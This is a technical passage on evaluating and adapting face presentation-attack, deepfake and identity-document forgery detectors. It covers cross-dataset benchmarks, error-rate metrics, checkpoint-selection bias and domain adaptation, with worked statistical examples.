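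The six detectors date from 2019 to 2023. Miyachi and Uys, who work for the detection company BitMind, ran their own newer detector on the same benchmark. Its AUC was 0.94 on the original swaps, 0.80 on the small ones, 0.86 after JPEG compression and nearly 1.00 after GPEN, perhaps because GPEN itself adds generated detail. Across all four conditions combined, a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of real photos missed 47% of the fakes. Both companies benefit commercially if free detectors look weak, but Sumsub has published its code and data, so others can check its results.

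### Alterations that destroy the evidence

Strong alterations can remove the trace that separates an attack from a bona fide image, and no detector could then succeed. Gaussian blur of width σ multiplies the strength of a regular ripple with period p by

exp(−2π²σ² / p²)

If the 6-pixel moiré from the earlier example varies the brightness by 10 grey levels, blur with σ = 1 reduces this to 5.8 levels, σ = 2 to 1.1 and σ = 3 to 0.07. An ordinary image file stores brightness in steps of one level, so the moiré is practically gone at σ = 3. The broad 21-pixel bands would keep two thirds of their strength under the same blur.

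If blur makes prints and real faces indistinguishable, every detector flags the same share q of both classes. BPCER is then q and APCER is 100% − q, so the two add up to 100% however good the detector is. The morph detector's EER of 27% at σ = 3 could therefore be because the detector depends too much on fine detail, or because the blur removed most of what distinguishes a morph.

When a detector fails on blurred images, training a second detector on such images can help show why. If the second detector separates the classes well, the blurred images still contain the evidence and the first detector failed to use it. If the second detector also fails, the blur may have removed the evidence, or the second detector may have been poorly trained.

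A high APCER under extreme blur is hard to interpret. BPCER remains meaningful, since honest people do send blurred selfies and the system either accepts them or does not. When an image contains too little information to judge, a third outcome, such as a request for a new photo, makes more sense than a forced choice, and the test should count it separately.

Alterations can also make a bona fide label doubtful. If GPEN replaces the skin in a genuine selfie with generated skin, it is unclear whether the detector should still accept the picture. Careless shrinking can create a moiré-like ripple in a finely woven shirt, a false sign that the picture was recaptured.

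The effect of an alteration also depends on whether the software applies it before or after the system shrinks the photo. Blur with σ = 3 pixels on a full-size phone photo becomes blur with σ = 0.75 pixels when the system shrinks the photo by a factor of four. The same blur applied after shrinking is four times as strong relative to the face.

### A test plan with 27 cells

Suppose a bank tests its detector on genuine selfies from three phones, at three light levels and three levels of JPEG compression. This gives 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 combinations, or cells. The test requires real phones, but the light levels can be set with lamps or by darkening the images digitally.

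The mean over all cells can hide a serious failure. If BPCER is 1% in 26 cells and 28% in the last, the mean is (26 × 1% + 28%) / 27 = 2%. The detector would meet a 3% limit on average but still reject 28% of honest customers in the last cell, which might contain strongly compressed images taken with the oldest phone in dim light.

The bank therefore needs enough images to judge each cell separately. If the detector flags 2% of the images in a cell, the 95% interval for its true BPCER there is:

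| Images in the cell | Flagged | 95% interval for BPCER |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2 | 0.2–7.0% |
| 300 | 6 | 0.7–4.3% |
| 1,000 | 20 | 1.2–3.1% |
| 3,000 | 60 | 1.5–2.6% |

With 100 images, either an excellent detector or a poor one could produce the result. About 1,000 images make the interval narrow enough to be useful, although it still just includes the 3% limit. At 1,000 images per cell, the plan would need 27,000 test images. Software makes the three compressed versions of each photo, so 9,000 photographs are enough with real lamps, or 3,000 if the darkening is also digital. The selfies in each cell should come from different people, because repeated pictures of the same face give less information. To measure APCER as well, the bank needs a similar number of images for each kind of attack.

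Reporting the worst cell instead of the mean usually overstates the true worst error rate, because the highest of 27 noisy results is likely to be high partly by chance. If the true BPCER were 2% in every cell and each cell had 100 independent images, the highest observed BPCER would average 5.2%, and there would be a 76% chance that at least one cell showed 5% or more. With 1,000 images per cell, the average highest value would fall to about 2.9%. Sharing photographs between cells reduces the overstatement but does not remove it, because those cells tend to have high or low results together.

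The bank can avoid this bias by using one set of people to find the worst cell and a new set to measure its BPCER. If it only wants to show that every cell is below 3%, it can instead require a stricter confidence level for each cell. For 95% confidence, a single cell needs 99 images without a false alarm. With a Bonferroni correction for all 27 cells, each cell needs 207 such images.

### How well digital changes predict real ones

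Results on digitally altered images may not carry over to real conditions, because digitally darkening a photo is different from taking one in the dark. Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025) examined this in *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*, using models that label each pixel of a street scene as road, car and so on. They altered clear photos with the 15 ImageNet-C alterations at medium strength, and compared each model's accuracy on them with its accuracy on real photos taken at night or in fog, rain or snow.

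Models that did well on the altered photos generally did well on the real ones, with a correlation of 0.76. For individual conditions the results varied widely:

| Digital alteration | Real condition | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Snow | Snow | 0.87 |
| Frost | Fog | 0.68 |
| Fog | Fog | 0.35 |
| Brightness | Night | 0.27 |

With a correlation of 0.27, performance under the digital change accounts for only about 7% (0.27²) of the variation in the models' performance at night. Digital frost also predicted performance in real fog better than digital fog did, so an alteration's name is a poor guide to what it predicts. The high average may partly reflect that some models are better than others under all conditions.

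Agnihotri and colleagues conclude that digitally altered images are a reliable substitute for real ones when comparing models. That may help a bank choose between vendors, but a bank with one detector needs to know that detector's actual BPCER in the dark. Even a perfect correlation between results on altered and real images would not provide this, because every model could make five times as many errors on real night photos as on darkened ones without changing the ranking.

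Digital darkening probably imitates real low light poorly because of how phones take photos in the dark. A phone lengthens the exposure and removes noise, so a real low-light selfie may be fairly bright and unnaturally smooth, whereas digital darkening with added noise makes the finished picture dark and grainy. A detector that mistakes smooth skin for a print would fail on the real photo and might pass the digital test. Applying the same darkening formula to every office-light photo would also probably not reproduce the large differences between phones that Howard and colleagues found in low light. Real captures such as those in ImageNet-ES include the camera's own response to the light.

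A bank can test whether digital darkening affects its own detector the way real darkness does. It photographs the same 300 people in office light and in a dark room, digitally darkens the office photos, and compares the detector's scores on all three sets. If false alarms rise from 1% to 2% with digital darkening but to 20% in the dark room, digital darkening is a poor substitute for real darkness when testing that detector, however realistic the images look.

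The objection is much weaker for resizing and recompression, because these changes are also digital in real use. If the bank runs its test images through its own upload software, the detector receives the files it would receive in service. The bank still can't be sure what happened to a picture before upload, for example how many messaging apps a customer's receipt has passed through.

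## Tests across datasets

The most common way to test robustness is to train a detector on one or more public datasets and test it on a dataset from another laboratory. Researchers don't have to record or edit any images themselves. The test images come from real cameras in unfamiliar rooms, so they contain differences that researchers might not have thought to simulate. But a bad result can be hard to explain because the researchers did not choose those differences.

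### The four-dataset face protocol

For face presentation attacks, the standard version uses OULU-NPU and three older collections of videos. Researchers train on three of the four, test on the fourth, and repeat this until each has served as the test. Yu and colleagues list what the collections contain:

| Collection | Year | People | Attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| CASIA | 2012 | 50 | Flat, wrapped and cut prints; replayed videos |
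| Replay-Attack | 2012 | 50 | Flat prints; replayed videos |
| MSU | 2014 | 35 | Flat prints; replayed videos |
| OULU-NPU | 2017 | 55 | Flat prints; replayed videos |

In a cut print, the attacker removes the eyes from the paper so that he can blink through the holes. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *FRT-PAD*, compared their own detector with earlier ones on this protocol. The half total error rates (HTER) were:

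| Detector | Year | Tested on MSU | Tested on CASIA | Tested on Replay-Attack | Tested on OULU-NPU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MS-LBP | 2011 | 29.8% | 54.3% | 50.3% | 50.3% |
| Binary CNN | 2014 | 29.3% | 34.9% | 34.5% | 29.6% |
| MADDG | 2019 | 17.7% | 24.5% | 22.2% | 27.9% |
| SSDG-R | 2020 | 7.4% | 10.4% | 11.7% | 15.6% |
| Zhang and colleagues | 2022 | 5.7% | 10.3% | 11.4% | 13.6% |

MS-LBP measures fine texture with a fixed formula, and Binary CNN is an early network trained on the two labels. MADDG and SSDG-R are domain generalisation methods, designed to learn features that work in all the training datasets. The 2022 detector uses features from a network trained to edit faces.

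MS-LBP did about as well as guessing, which gives an HTER of 50%, on three of the four collections. By 2022 the errors had fallen to between 6% and 14%, but those figures are four years old and don't show how well the best detectors of 2026 perform. Stronger standard networks account for part of the fall. Zhang and colleagues also tested a ResNet-18 without any generalisation method, and it had a lower HTER than MADDG on every collection except Replay-Attack.

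IDA, an early detector that measures blur and colour distortion, did much worse than guessing on MSU, a collection that its own developers had built. Its AUC was 0.28, which means it usually scored a genuine video as more suspicious than an attack. Reversing its scores would have raised the AUC to 0.72. Genuine videos and attacks still differed in blur and colour in the new collection, but the differences that had indicated one class now tended to indicate the other.

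CASIA is the only collection with wrapped and cut prints, so a test on CASIA includes types of attack that are absent from the training collections. Yet the two newest detectors made more errors on OULU-NPU than on CASIA, even though all of OULU-NPU's attack types occur in the training collections. New cameras, rooms, printers and screens are the more likely reason, although the protocol cannot separate their effects.

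Small differences in the table may be due to chance. MSU has only 70 genuine videos and 210 attacks. If a detector's true BPCER and APCER are both 6%, its HTER on that many videos has a standard deviation of about 1.6 percentage points, which is close to the 1.7-point difference between the two newest detectors on MSU.

### An AUC of 0.88 with a BPCER of 88%

Zhang and colleagues also ran a harder test, in which they trained on OULU-NPU and MSU and tested on CASIA and Replay-Attack together. Besides AUC and HTER, they reported BPCER at the threshold where APCER is 1%. Their three versions here differ in how they process the borrowed features:

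| Detector | AUC | HTER | BPCER at an APCER of 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| SSDG-R | 0.881 | 20.9% | 90.3% |
| Dense graph version | 0.880 | 18.8% | 87.9% |
| Transformer version | 0.877 | 20.6% | 65.5% |
| Step-by-step graph version | 0.907 | 17.0% | 58.3% |

The dense graph version would have to reject 88% of honest users to stop 99% of attacks, despite its AUC of 0.88. A small group of very convincing attacks hardly affects AUC, but to stop 99% of attacks, the threshold has to be low enough to catch nearly all of that group. Most honest images also score above that threshold.

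If the scores of both classes followed normal distributions with the same spread, an AUC of 0.88 would imply a BPCER of 75% at an APCER of 1%. The actual BPCER was 88%, so some attacks must have resembled genuine videos more closely than this model predicts. The transformer version has almost the same AUC but a BPCER 22 percentage points lower, so AUC is a poor predictor of BPCER at a strict threshold.

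The HTER of 18.8% comes from a different threshold, since the mean of the two error rates is 44% at an APCER of 1%. A bank might accept more than 1% of attacks to keep its customers, but under the same normal model, an APCER of 10% would still give a BPCER of 35%. The vendors in the test by Howard and colleagues fixed BPCER at 1% instead, and under the model 75% of attacks would be accepted at that threshold.

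Even these figures are favourable to the detectors, because finding the threshold where APCER is exactly 1% requires labelled attacks from the test collections. A bank that kept its old threshold could do worse.

### Identity documents and receipts

*Receipt Replay OOD* tests whether a detector of photographed screens still works when the object on the screen changes. Its author trained three networks on DLC-2021, a public collection with ten types of identity document, and tested them on receipts. Each AUC is the average of three training runs:

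| Network | AUC on identity documents | AUC on receipts |
|---|---|---|
| Custom network, trained from scratch | 0.895 | 0.478 |
| EfficientNet, pretrained on everyday photos | 0.885 | 0.653 |
| ViT, with fixed features from the general-purpose model DINOv2 | 0.871 | 0.822 |

The ranking on receipts is the reverse of the ranking on identity documents. A company that chose by the first column would have picked a network that does no better than guessing on receipts. With this many receipts, chance would shift each AUC by only 2 or 3 points either way, provided the images are independent.

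The result fits the idea that general pretraining keeps a detector from learning the peculiarities of one dataset. But the networks also differ in architecture and in how much of each was trainable, so pretraining may not be the only cause. The recaptures come from two laptops and three phones, and most of the receipts are black and white. Since the paper reports only AUC, the network that scored 0.822 could still reject many genuine receipts at a threshold set on identity documents.

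In *IDNet*, Guan, Wang and colleagues (2024) generated 837,060 images of 20 types of identity document from US states and European countries to study forgery detection. They trained detectors of face morphs on one type of document and tested them on others. Three detectors correctly classified 97.6% to 100% of images of the type they were trained on, but only 53.4% to 62.1% of images of other types.

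These figures are accuracies on test sets of 1,000 genuine portraits and 1,000 morphs, so guessing would score 50%. At an accuracy of 53.4%, BPCER and APCER add up to 93.2%. The detector might flag nearly every genuine portrait or miss nearly every morph, but Guan and colleagues do not report which.

This test used no camera, so it measures the effect of a new document design rather than new light or a new phone. The same generated faces appear on every type of document, so fewer other differences affect the result than is usual in a test across collections. The portrait is transparent and monochrome on an Arizona driver's licence, opaque and coloured in a Greek passport, and cropped, opaque and monochrome on a Finnish identity card. Detectors that had been almost perfect failed because of such differences in design.

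The drop in accuracy depended on the type of fraud. In tests across West Virginia and Arizona licences, morph detection fell from about 98% to between 51% and 54%. Detection of substituted portraits fell less, from 89% to 71% in one direction and to 80% in the other. The substitutes are photos that break the rules for identity portraits, 80% of the available ones because the head is turned. A turned head is visible on any licence, while the faint traces of a morph change with how the licence reproduces the portrait.

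A detector trained on Finnish cards to find a mixture of frauds classified only 13.4% of Albanian passports correctly. Reversing its answers would have made 86.6% of them correct, so, as with IDA, it was still responding to something that separated the classes.

Another IDNet result shows why the class shares matter. Guan and colleagues trained three networks on Finnish cards from SIDTD, a much smaller collection of forged documents, and tested them on Finnish cards from IDNet. All three scored 67.2%. IDNet contains two forgeries of the relevant kinds for every genuine card. If the test kept those proportions, a detector that flagged every card would score about 67%, so the three networks may have learned nothing from SIDTD that applied to IDNet. When trained on IDNet and tested on SIDTD, all three scored 100%. Testing in only one direction would have given a misleading picture of how similar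 the two collections are.

### What changes between two collections

When a face detector is trained on OULU-NPU and tested on CASIA, the cameras, rooms, people, printers, screens and video compression all change at once. Zhang and colleagues cropped every face and resized it to 256 by 256 pixels to reduce the influence of background and resolution. Cropping removes most of the room, but a face from a poor camera stays blurred after resizing. Only experiments that vary one factor at a time, such as those with controlled lamps and phones, can show which change caused the errors.

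The test collection may also simply be harder. Guan and colleagues trained a morph detector called MixFaceNet-S on four collections of portraits, one with generated faces and three with real people, and tested it on all of them. The accuracies were:

| Trained on | Tested on IDNet faces | Tested on FRLL | Tested on FERET | Tested on FRGC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IDNet faces | 98.7% | 92.8% | 79.1% | 82.0% |
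| FRLL | 89.7% | 98.3% | 78.4% | 81.3% |
| FERET | 94.0% | 94.6% | 85.2% | 83.9% |
| FRGC | 92.8% | 93.3% | 80.5% | 87.2% |

The detector trained on FRLL drops from 98.3% on FRLL to 78.4% on FERET, a loss of about 20 points. But a detector trained on FERET itself reaches only 85.2% there. About 13 of the 20 points therefore reflect how hard FERET is for this detector, and about 7 reflect the unfamiliar training data. The detector trained on FERET also does better on FRLL than on FERET. Readers can't separate these two effects if a study reports only the drop from one dataset to another.

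Datasets can also differ in what they label as fraud. A detector trained on IDNet's substituted portraits learns to flag a turned head, because the rules for identity photos forbid it. In a collection of ordinary selfies, the same picture would count as bona fide, so the detector would appear to raise many false alarms, although its flags match the definition of fraud in its training data.

Some weaknesses remain hidden because both collections have the same bias. If only the real pictures in both are JPEG-compressed, as in the benchmarks that Keuper and Keuper described, a detector that looks just for traces of JPEG compression would score perfectly on both. But it would accept every fake at a bank that compresses every upload.

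Image size can act as a shortcut in the same way. If all the fakes are 512 pixels wide and all the real photos are 4,000, reducing both to the model's input size removes far more detail from the real photos. Researchers can check for both shortcuts by giving the two classes the same size and compression before training and testing, then measuring how much the score changes.

### What deepfake benchmarks reward

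In their 2026 audit, Pagon and colleagues used simple classifiers on general-purpose features to check the benchmarks. If such a classifier does nearly as well as a specialised detector, a high benchmark score is weak evidence that a detector has learned anything specific to forgery.

For video, the simple classifier was trained on real videos and on fakes from a single generator, Open-Sora, then tested on fakes from 31 generators. Its average AUC was 0.885, and the best specialised detector's was 0.898. For faces, it was trained on one version of Celeb-DF and tested on the next, which contains fakes made with 22 methods. Its AUC was 0.797, and the best specialised detector's was 0.830. The other seven detectors had AUCs between 0.675 and 0.723.

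The simple classifiers came close to the best detectors, but they did not solve the benchmarks. On video, their AUC was 1.00 for Open-Sora, the generator in the training data, but only 0.63 for wan, the hardest generator. An average over generators is therefore a poor guide to how well a classifier will detect output from the one a fraudster uses.

The audit's results might also be explained by how much general-purpose models learn about texture, some of which may be what a fraud detector needs. For faces, the best features came from the sixth layer of the network, and early layers tend to encode fine detail. The same kind of classifier had an AUC of 0.483 at the eleventh layer. Pagon and colleagues chose which layer to report by its test results, so someone who had to choose a layer in advance would probably do worse.

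### Choosing the model and the checkpoint

In most tests across datasets, the labels of the target images influence the result, even though no target image is used in training. A developer tries several network designs and settings, and each training run produces a series of checkpoints, which are copies of the network saved at different stages. The labels influence the result when the developer compares all these versions on the target collection and publishes the best score.

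Such selection is sometimes done openly. Zhang and colleagues compared different kinds of borrowed features and ways of processing them, in tests that included all four face collections as targets. They then used the best combination for the main comparison on the same collections.

A small test set makes the effect larger. Suppose a developer has 20 versions of a detector, all with a true HTER of 6%, and tests each on MSU's 280 videos. With the standard deviation of 1.6 points calculated above, the best of the 20 would score about 3% by luck if their errors were independent. In practice the versions tend to fail on the same videos, so the gain is smaller. *PairCLIP-SWA* (Nakib, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026) cites Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, who found that many domain generalisation methods did no better than ordinary training once all of them followed the same selection rule.

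The honest alternative is to choose a checkpoint on validation images, which the developer holds back from the training collection. That can go wrong too. Nakib and colleagues trained a detector of fake faces on a benchmark derived from the OpenForensics collection, and used 39,428 validation images to compare checkpoints. They then tested the checkpoints on 10,905 images that had played no part in training or selection. One of the candidates was an average of the network's weights over the later stages of training:

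| | Checkpoint with the best validation accuracy | Average of the later weights |
|---|---|---|
| Validation accuracy | 98.43% | 97.67% |
| Validation BPCER | 2.2% | 0.4% |
| Validation APCER | 1.0% | 4.3% |
| Test accuracy | 88.85% | 94.76% |
| Test BPCER | 21.1% | 5.1% |
| Test APCER | 1.3% | 5.4% |

The checkpoint with the highest validation accuracy made 1,216 errors on the test images, while the averaged network, which had the lowest, made 571. Of the 1,216 errors, 94% were genuine photos that the detector rejected. Nakib and colleagues suspect that it had learned to treat noise and odd colours as signs of forgery, because it was never trained on artificially degraded genuine photos.

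The ranking had only three entries, two with identical scores, and the result comes from one training run. The test and validation images came from the same benchmark, so the gap between two separate collections could be larger or smaller. Still, the difference in test accuracy is far too large to come from the random choice of test images.

The favoured checkpoint's main problem may have been a badly placed threshold. Nakib and colleagues fitted a new classifier to a simplified map of each network's features, using labels for 1,000 of the test images, and it classified 97.8% of them correctly for both networks. The favoured checkpoint's features therefore still separated real from fake. All the error rates in the table use a fixed threshold of 0.5, and the paper gives no AUC or EER for this benchmark to confirm the explanation.

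Nakib and colleagues recommend selecting by balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on the two classes. Here, this would have led to the same choice, because the validation set was already almost balanced. Comparing the two error rates separately would have helped more. The averaged network's BPCER on the validation images was less than a fifth of the other network's, so a bank mainly concerned with not rejecting honest customers would have preferred it from the start.

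With four face collections, researchers could train on two, choose the checkpoint and threshold on the third, and use the fourth only once, for the final score. The drawback is that this leaves less training data. When Zhang and colleagues trained on three collections, their detector's HTER was 10.3% on CASIA and 11.4% on Replay-Attack, but when they trained on two, it was 17.0% on CASIA and Replay-Attack combined.

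## Trials of domain adaptation, which uses images from the new setting

Domain adaptation adjusts a detector with target images, which come from the setting where it will work. A test across datasets, by contrast, uses target images only for the final scoring. Depending on the adaptation method, a company needs the original training data, unlabelled target images, or a few labelled ones.

### Matching features with unlabelled images

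A bank that has kept its training data and collected unlabelled selfies from a new phone can train a network to classify the old images correctly and also give both sets similar features. CORAL (correlation alignment) compares the covariance matrices C_S and C_T of the d source and target features:

L_CORAL = (1 / 4d²) · Σ (C_S,ij − C_T,ij)², summed over all i and j

Training minimises the classification error on source images plus λ · L_CORAL, where λ is a weight the developer chooses. Suppose two features have variances of 1 and 1 on the old phones and 4 and 1 on the new one, and their covariance rises from 0.5 to 1. L_CORAL is then (3² + 0.5² + 0.5² + 0²) / 16 = 0.59.

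Covariances do not depend on the mean, so if the new phone adds the same amount to a feature in every picture, L_CORAL stays at 0 and the method does not correct the shift. A change in the share of attacks, however, produces a loss even when the phone is the same. Suppose a feature averages −2 for honest images and +2 for attacks, with a standard deviation of 1 in each class. Its variance is 5 in training data with 50% attacks and 1.16 in live traffic with 1%, so the loss is 3.7, and training will distort the feature to remove a difference that the camera did not cause.

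The domain-adversarial neural network (DANN) has a feature extractor f, a classifier y that predicts attack or bona fide, and a second classifier d that predicts whether an image comes from the source or the target. The objective is

min over f and y, max over d: L_y(f, y) − λ · L_d(f, d)

where L_y and L_d are the losses of the two classifiers. Each training step works as follows:

1. The extractor computes features for a batch of labelled source images and unlabelled target images.
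2. The label classifier processes the source features, which gives L_y. The domain classifier processes all the features, which gives L_d.
3. Each classifier changes its own weights to lower its own loss.
4. The gradients, which state how each loss would respond to a change in the features, travel back to the extractor. On the way, a gradient-reversal layer multiplies the domain classifier's gradient by −λ. In the forward direction this layer changes nothing.
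5. The extractor updates its weights with the sum of the two gradients.

Suppose the gradient for one feature is 0.3 from the classification loss L_y and 0.5 from the domain loss L_d, and λ is 0.4. The extractor receives 0.3 − 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.1. The update still lowers the feature, which helps to separate the classes, but only a third as much as L_y alone would, because lowering it also makes the new phone easier to recognise. Such alignment can match the wrong classes when the share of attacks differs between the old and new settings (see the section on theory).

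Trials on faces give alignment modest support. Hsu, Hsu and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Multi-Modal Face Anti-Spoofing with Domain Adaptation*, used four collections of colour, infrared and depth images, training on three and adapting to the fourth. Three earlier adaptation methods, which align features or gradients between source and target, had average HTERs of 21.9% to 24.5%, compared with 19.3% for MMDG, a method that uses no target images. On the collection where MMDG made the most errors, two of the three beat it by about 2 points. The comparison may be somewhat unfair because Hsu and colleagues had to extend two of the methods from colour images to three kinds of input. None of the three adaptation methods is plain DANN.

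Two adaptation methods did slightly worse than SSDG-R, a 2020 method that uses no target images. *Generative Domain Adaptation for Face Anti-Spoofing* (2022) restyles target images to look like source images. Its HTER averaged 11.5% on the four standard face collections, against 11.3% for SSDG-R, according to results compiled in *Optimal Transport-Guided Source-Free Adaptation for Face Anti-Spoofing* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025). *Unsupervised Compound Domain Adaptation for Face Anti-Spoofing* (Panwar, Singh and colleagues, 2021) adapts a detector to a target that mixes several new kinds of attack. In a test on unfamiliar three-dimensional attacks, its AUC was 0.80, against 0.82 for SSDG-R.

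### Self-training

In self-training, the detector labels the target images itself, then learns from the labels it is most confident about, called pseudo-labels. *Test-Time Curriculum for Open-Set AIGC Detection* (Zhang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) applied this to detectors of generated images. The method runs three rounds, lowering the minimum confidence for accepting a label from 90% to 80% and then 70%. Each round takes equal numbers of images labelled real and fake, and a penalty keeps the detector's weights close to their original values.

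Adaptation raised balanced accuracy from 81.6% to 93.0% on a benchmark of 17 generators. A random sample of 10,000 unlabelled images was enough to reach 94.5%, in 0.8 hours on one graphics processor. Accuracy on images not used in the adaptation differed by at most 0.1 points, so the detector had not just memorised the target images. On Chameleon, a collection of images found in circulation, adaptation raised accuracy from 62.4% to 91.1%.

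These are large gains, and the same settings produced them on every benchmark. But most of the shift came from new generators, which makes it an attack shift, and the study does not compare the method with fine-tuning on labelled images. The method also combines predictions at three image sizes, which accounts for part of the improvement. In a separate test on another benchmark, self-training at a single size raised accuracy from 82.9% to 92.9%. When the researchers made each round favour the least confident of the accepted images, accuracy fell to 83.8%, because more of those images had wrong labels.

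The results of the face trial by Hsu and colleagues also depended on how the detector chose its labels. When it averaged the scores from colour, infrared and depth images, the HTER after adaptation was 18.2%. The HTER was 8.6% when the detector gave less weight to whichever input produced unstable predictions. With only colour images, as for most phone selfies, the weighted version still had an HTER of 18.9%. Hsu and colleagues also report that pseudo-labels were less reliable for skin tones missing from the training data. Their method's HTER was 15.4% when the source data had the wider range of skin tones and 25.7% when the target data did.

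### Adaptation without the source data

A bank that buys a detector seldom gets the images it was trained on. *Identity Card Presentation Attack Detection* (2025) attributes the shortage of identity-card images largely to European data-protection law, and vendors also have commercial reasons to keep their data private. Source-free adaptation therefore uses only the trained model and images from the new setting. In the comparison by Li and colleagues, SDA-FAS, a source-free method, averaged a half total error rate (HTER) of 3.8% on the four face collections. The best earlier method that used no images from the new setting had an HTER of 3.6%, although many others had around 10%.

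Li and colleagues, most of whom work at Amazon, also withhold the model's weights, because a client who had them could copy the model or search it for weaknesses. The client receives only the features of its own images and 50 prototypes per class, typical feature vectors that summarise the training data. It labels ten honest images and ten attacks from its own setting. The software then calculates how to move the prototypes onto these images with the least total movement, a method known as optimal transport. One version uses the moved prototypes directly. The other generates points between the old and new positions and trains a small classifier on them.

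The HTERs on the four collections were:

| | MSU | CASIA | Replay-Attack | OULU-NPU | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No target images | 2.6% | 2.2% | 5.3% | 3.6% | 3.4% |
| Only the means of the 20 target images | 3.3% | 3.2% | 8.0% | 3.3% | 4.4% |
| Moved prototypes | 2.4% | 2.7% | 5.2% | 3.0% | 3.3% |
| Plain linear classifier | 2.1% | 2.2% | 5.4% | 3.1% | 3.2% |
| Classifier with intermediate points | 2.1% | 2.0% | 4.9% | 2.6% | 2.9% |

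The plain linear classifier, a simple form of fine-tuning, is trained on the prototypes and the 20 images together. It accounts for 0.2 of the 0.5 points gained. Using the 20 images alone, without the source knowledge, was worse than not adapting. The differences are also small. MSU has 210 attack videos, so classifying one more attack correctly lowers the HTER by 0.24 points, and the whole gain on MSU is equivalent to classifying two more videos correctly.

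On MSU, the plain classifier's true-positive rate at a false-positive rate of 1% was 79%, compared with more than 90% without adaptation. HTER does not reflect this drawback.

A bank can easily collect honest selfies but would have to stage attacks. When Li and colleagues used ten honest images and no attacks to move the prototypes, the HTER fell slightly on two collections, stayed the same on one, and rose from 5.3% to 6.4% on Replay-Attack. The average HTER was 3.6%, a little worse than with no target images.

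### Adaptation to the incoming stream

Test-time adaptation changes the detector while it is in use. The simplest form updates the normalisation layers that many networks have. Each layer subtracts a feature's mean and divides by its standard deviation, using values stored during training. If a new phone adds 1 to the feature in every picture, recalculating the mean from incoming pictures cancels the change.

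However, the recalculated mean also depends on the share of attacks. The earlier feature averages −2 for honest images and +2 for attacks. If the detector flags everything above the mean, it flags 2.3% of honest images in balanced training data, where the mean is 0. In live traffic from the same cameras, with 1% attacks, the mean is −1.96, so after the update the detector flags 48% of honest images.

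TENT, which *Dual Strategies for Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) credits with starting a whole family of methods, makes the detector more confident. For a predicted attack probability p, it lowers the entropy

H(p) = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p)

by adjusting a few parameters, usually those in the normalisation layers. A probability of 60% has an entropy of 0.67, and one of 95% has 0.20. The formula does not contain the correct label. A detector that calls every selfie honest with near-certainty has almost no entropy and misses every attack.

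*Multi-Hypothesis Test-Time Adaptation to Mitigate Underspecification* (2026) reports two runs of DeYO, a successor to TENT, on heavily blurred images. The runs differed only in the random seed and ended with nearly the same entropy, 0.247 and 0.241, but their accuracies were 45.1% and 34.6%. Low entropy is therefore poor evidence that an adaptation has worked.

Zhang, Gu and colleagues tested several of these methods on their 17 generators, starting each time from the same detector, which had a balanced accuracy of 81.6%. TENT and a variant called SAR lowered this to almost 50%, the level of random guessing. EATA, which skips uncertain images, also did much worse than the original detector. CoTTA, which averages predictions over altered copies of each image, reached 83.8%, and T3A, which adjusts class prototypes, reached 84.4%.

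### A few labelled documents from a new country

Most detectors of false identity cards learn from only one to three types of document, according to *Can Foundation Models Generalise the Presentation Attack Detection Capabilities on ID Cards?* (2025). A company that expands abroad therefore needs to add countries cheaply. Rocamora, Espín and Tapia (2024), in *Few-Shot Learning*, tried to do this using cards they had printed on plastic from digital templates, and photos of those cards on screens. Two of the three researchers work at Facephi, a vendor of identity checks.

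They used a prototypical network, which averages the features of a few labelled examples of each class and assigns a new image to the nearer average. During training, the network repeatedly receives a small set of examples and has to classify other images with them. The first version learned from 19,696 Spanish and Chilean images. Two further versions also learned from five identities from Costa Rica (326 images) or Argentina (55 images). The EERs were:

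| Tested on | Spain and Chile only | With Costa Rica | With Argentina |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spain | 6.5% | 8.2% | 7.8% |
| Chile | 1.0% | 1.7% | 2.3% |
| Costa Rica | 19.5% | 5.3% | 24.1% |
| Argentina | 14.6% | 14.6% | 2.1% |

When Rocamora and colleagues added images from a new country, results for that country improved greatly. At an APCER of 1%, BPCER fell from 70% to 18% for Costa Rica and from 62% to 5% for Argentina. But results did not improve for the other new country, and they became slightly worse for both original countries. Rocamora and colleagues call the Costa Rican result after adding Argentina "still competitive", although at an APCER of 1% that detector would reject 96% of genuine Costa Rican cards.

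The prototypical network's contribution is unclear because the study did not compare it with an ordinary network fine-tuned on the same new images. The final test also used only five identities from each new country, so a few unusual cards could have changed the result. Facephi has since announced a follow-up paper on the same problem, *From Simulation to Production*.

### Resetting the threshold alone

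A bank can also leave the detector unchanged and move only its threshold. With 299 genuine selfies from the new phone, it could set the threshold just below the third-highest score. The expected BPCER is then 3/300 = 1%, but the true value could easily be anywhere from 0.2% to 2.4%. With 2,999 selfies and the thirtieth-highest score, the range narrows to about 0.7–1.4%. This method needs no attack images, but without them the bank cannot measure APCER at the new threshold.

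The identity-card trial allows an indirect comparison between retraining and choosing a new threshold. The EER is already calculated at such a threshold, chosen with the correct labels of the test images. For Costa Rican cards, the original detector's EER was 19.5%, so no threshold could have brought both error rates below that figure. The detector ranked many attacks below genuine cards, and changing the threshold does not change the ranking. Adding five identities to the training data reduced the EER to 5.3%.

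The opposite seems to apply to the fake-face detector that Nakib and colleagues tested. Its features still separated the classes well, although it rejected 21% of genuine photos. A company can tell the two cases apart by measuring AUC on a few hundred labelled images from the new setting. If AUC is as high as before, a new threshold may be enough.

### Learning from live traffic

Live traffic at a bank differs from the benchmarks in these trials mainly because it contains few attacks. Suppose 100 of 10,000 selfies are attacks, and a new phone has raised BPCER to 10% while APCER is 40%. The detector flags 990 honest selfies and 60 attacks. If it is then trained on its own labels, 94% of the images labelled as attacks are honest selfies. The 40 missed attacks are labelled as honest, which makes similar attacks harder to catch.

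Keeping only confident labels helps if the false alarms are less confident than the correct ones, but a new camera can make a detector confidently wrong. Taking equal numbers from each class worked well for Zhang, Gu and colleagues, but it could do harm here because most of the attack labels are wrong and they would get half of the weight. One of their benchmarks has the opposite imbalance, with 3,100 real images and 124,000 generated ones.

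Fraudsters can also influence a model that learns from submissions. For example, a detector might use a single feature that averages 0 for honest images and 4 for attacks, with the boundary halfway, at 2. A fraudster submits prints that score 1.9, which the detector accepts. If these prints make up 20% of the accepted images in the next update, the average it learns for honest images rises to 0.38 and the boundary moves to 2.19, so the detector accepts some prints it used to reject.

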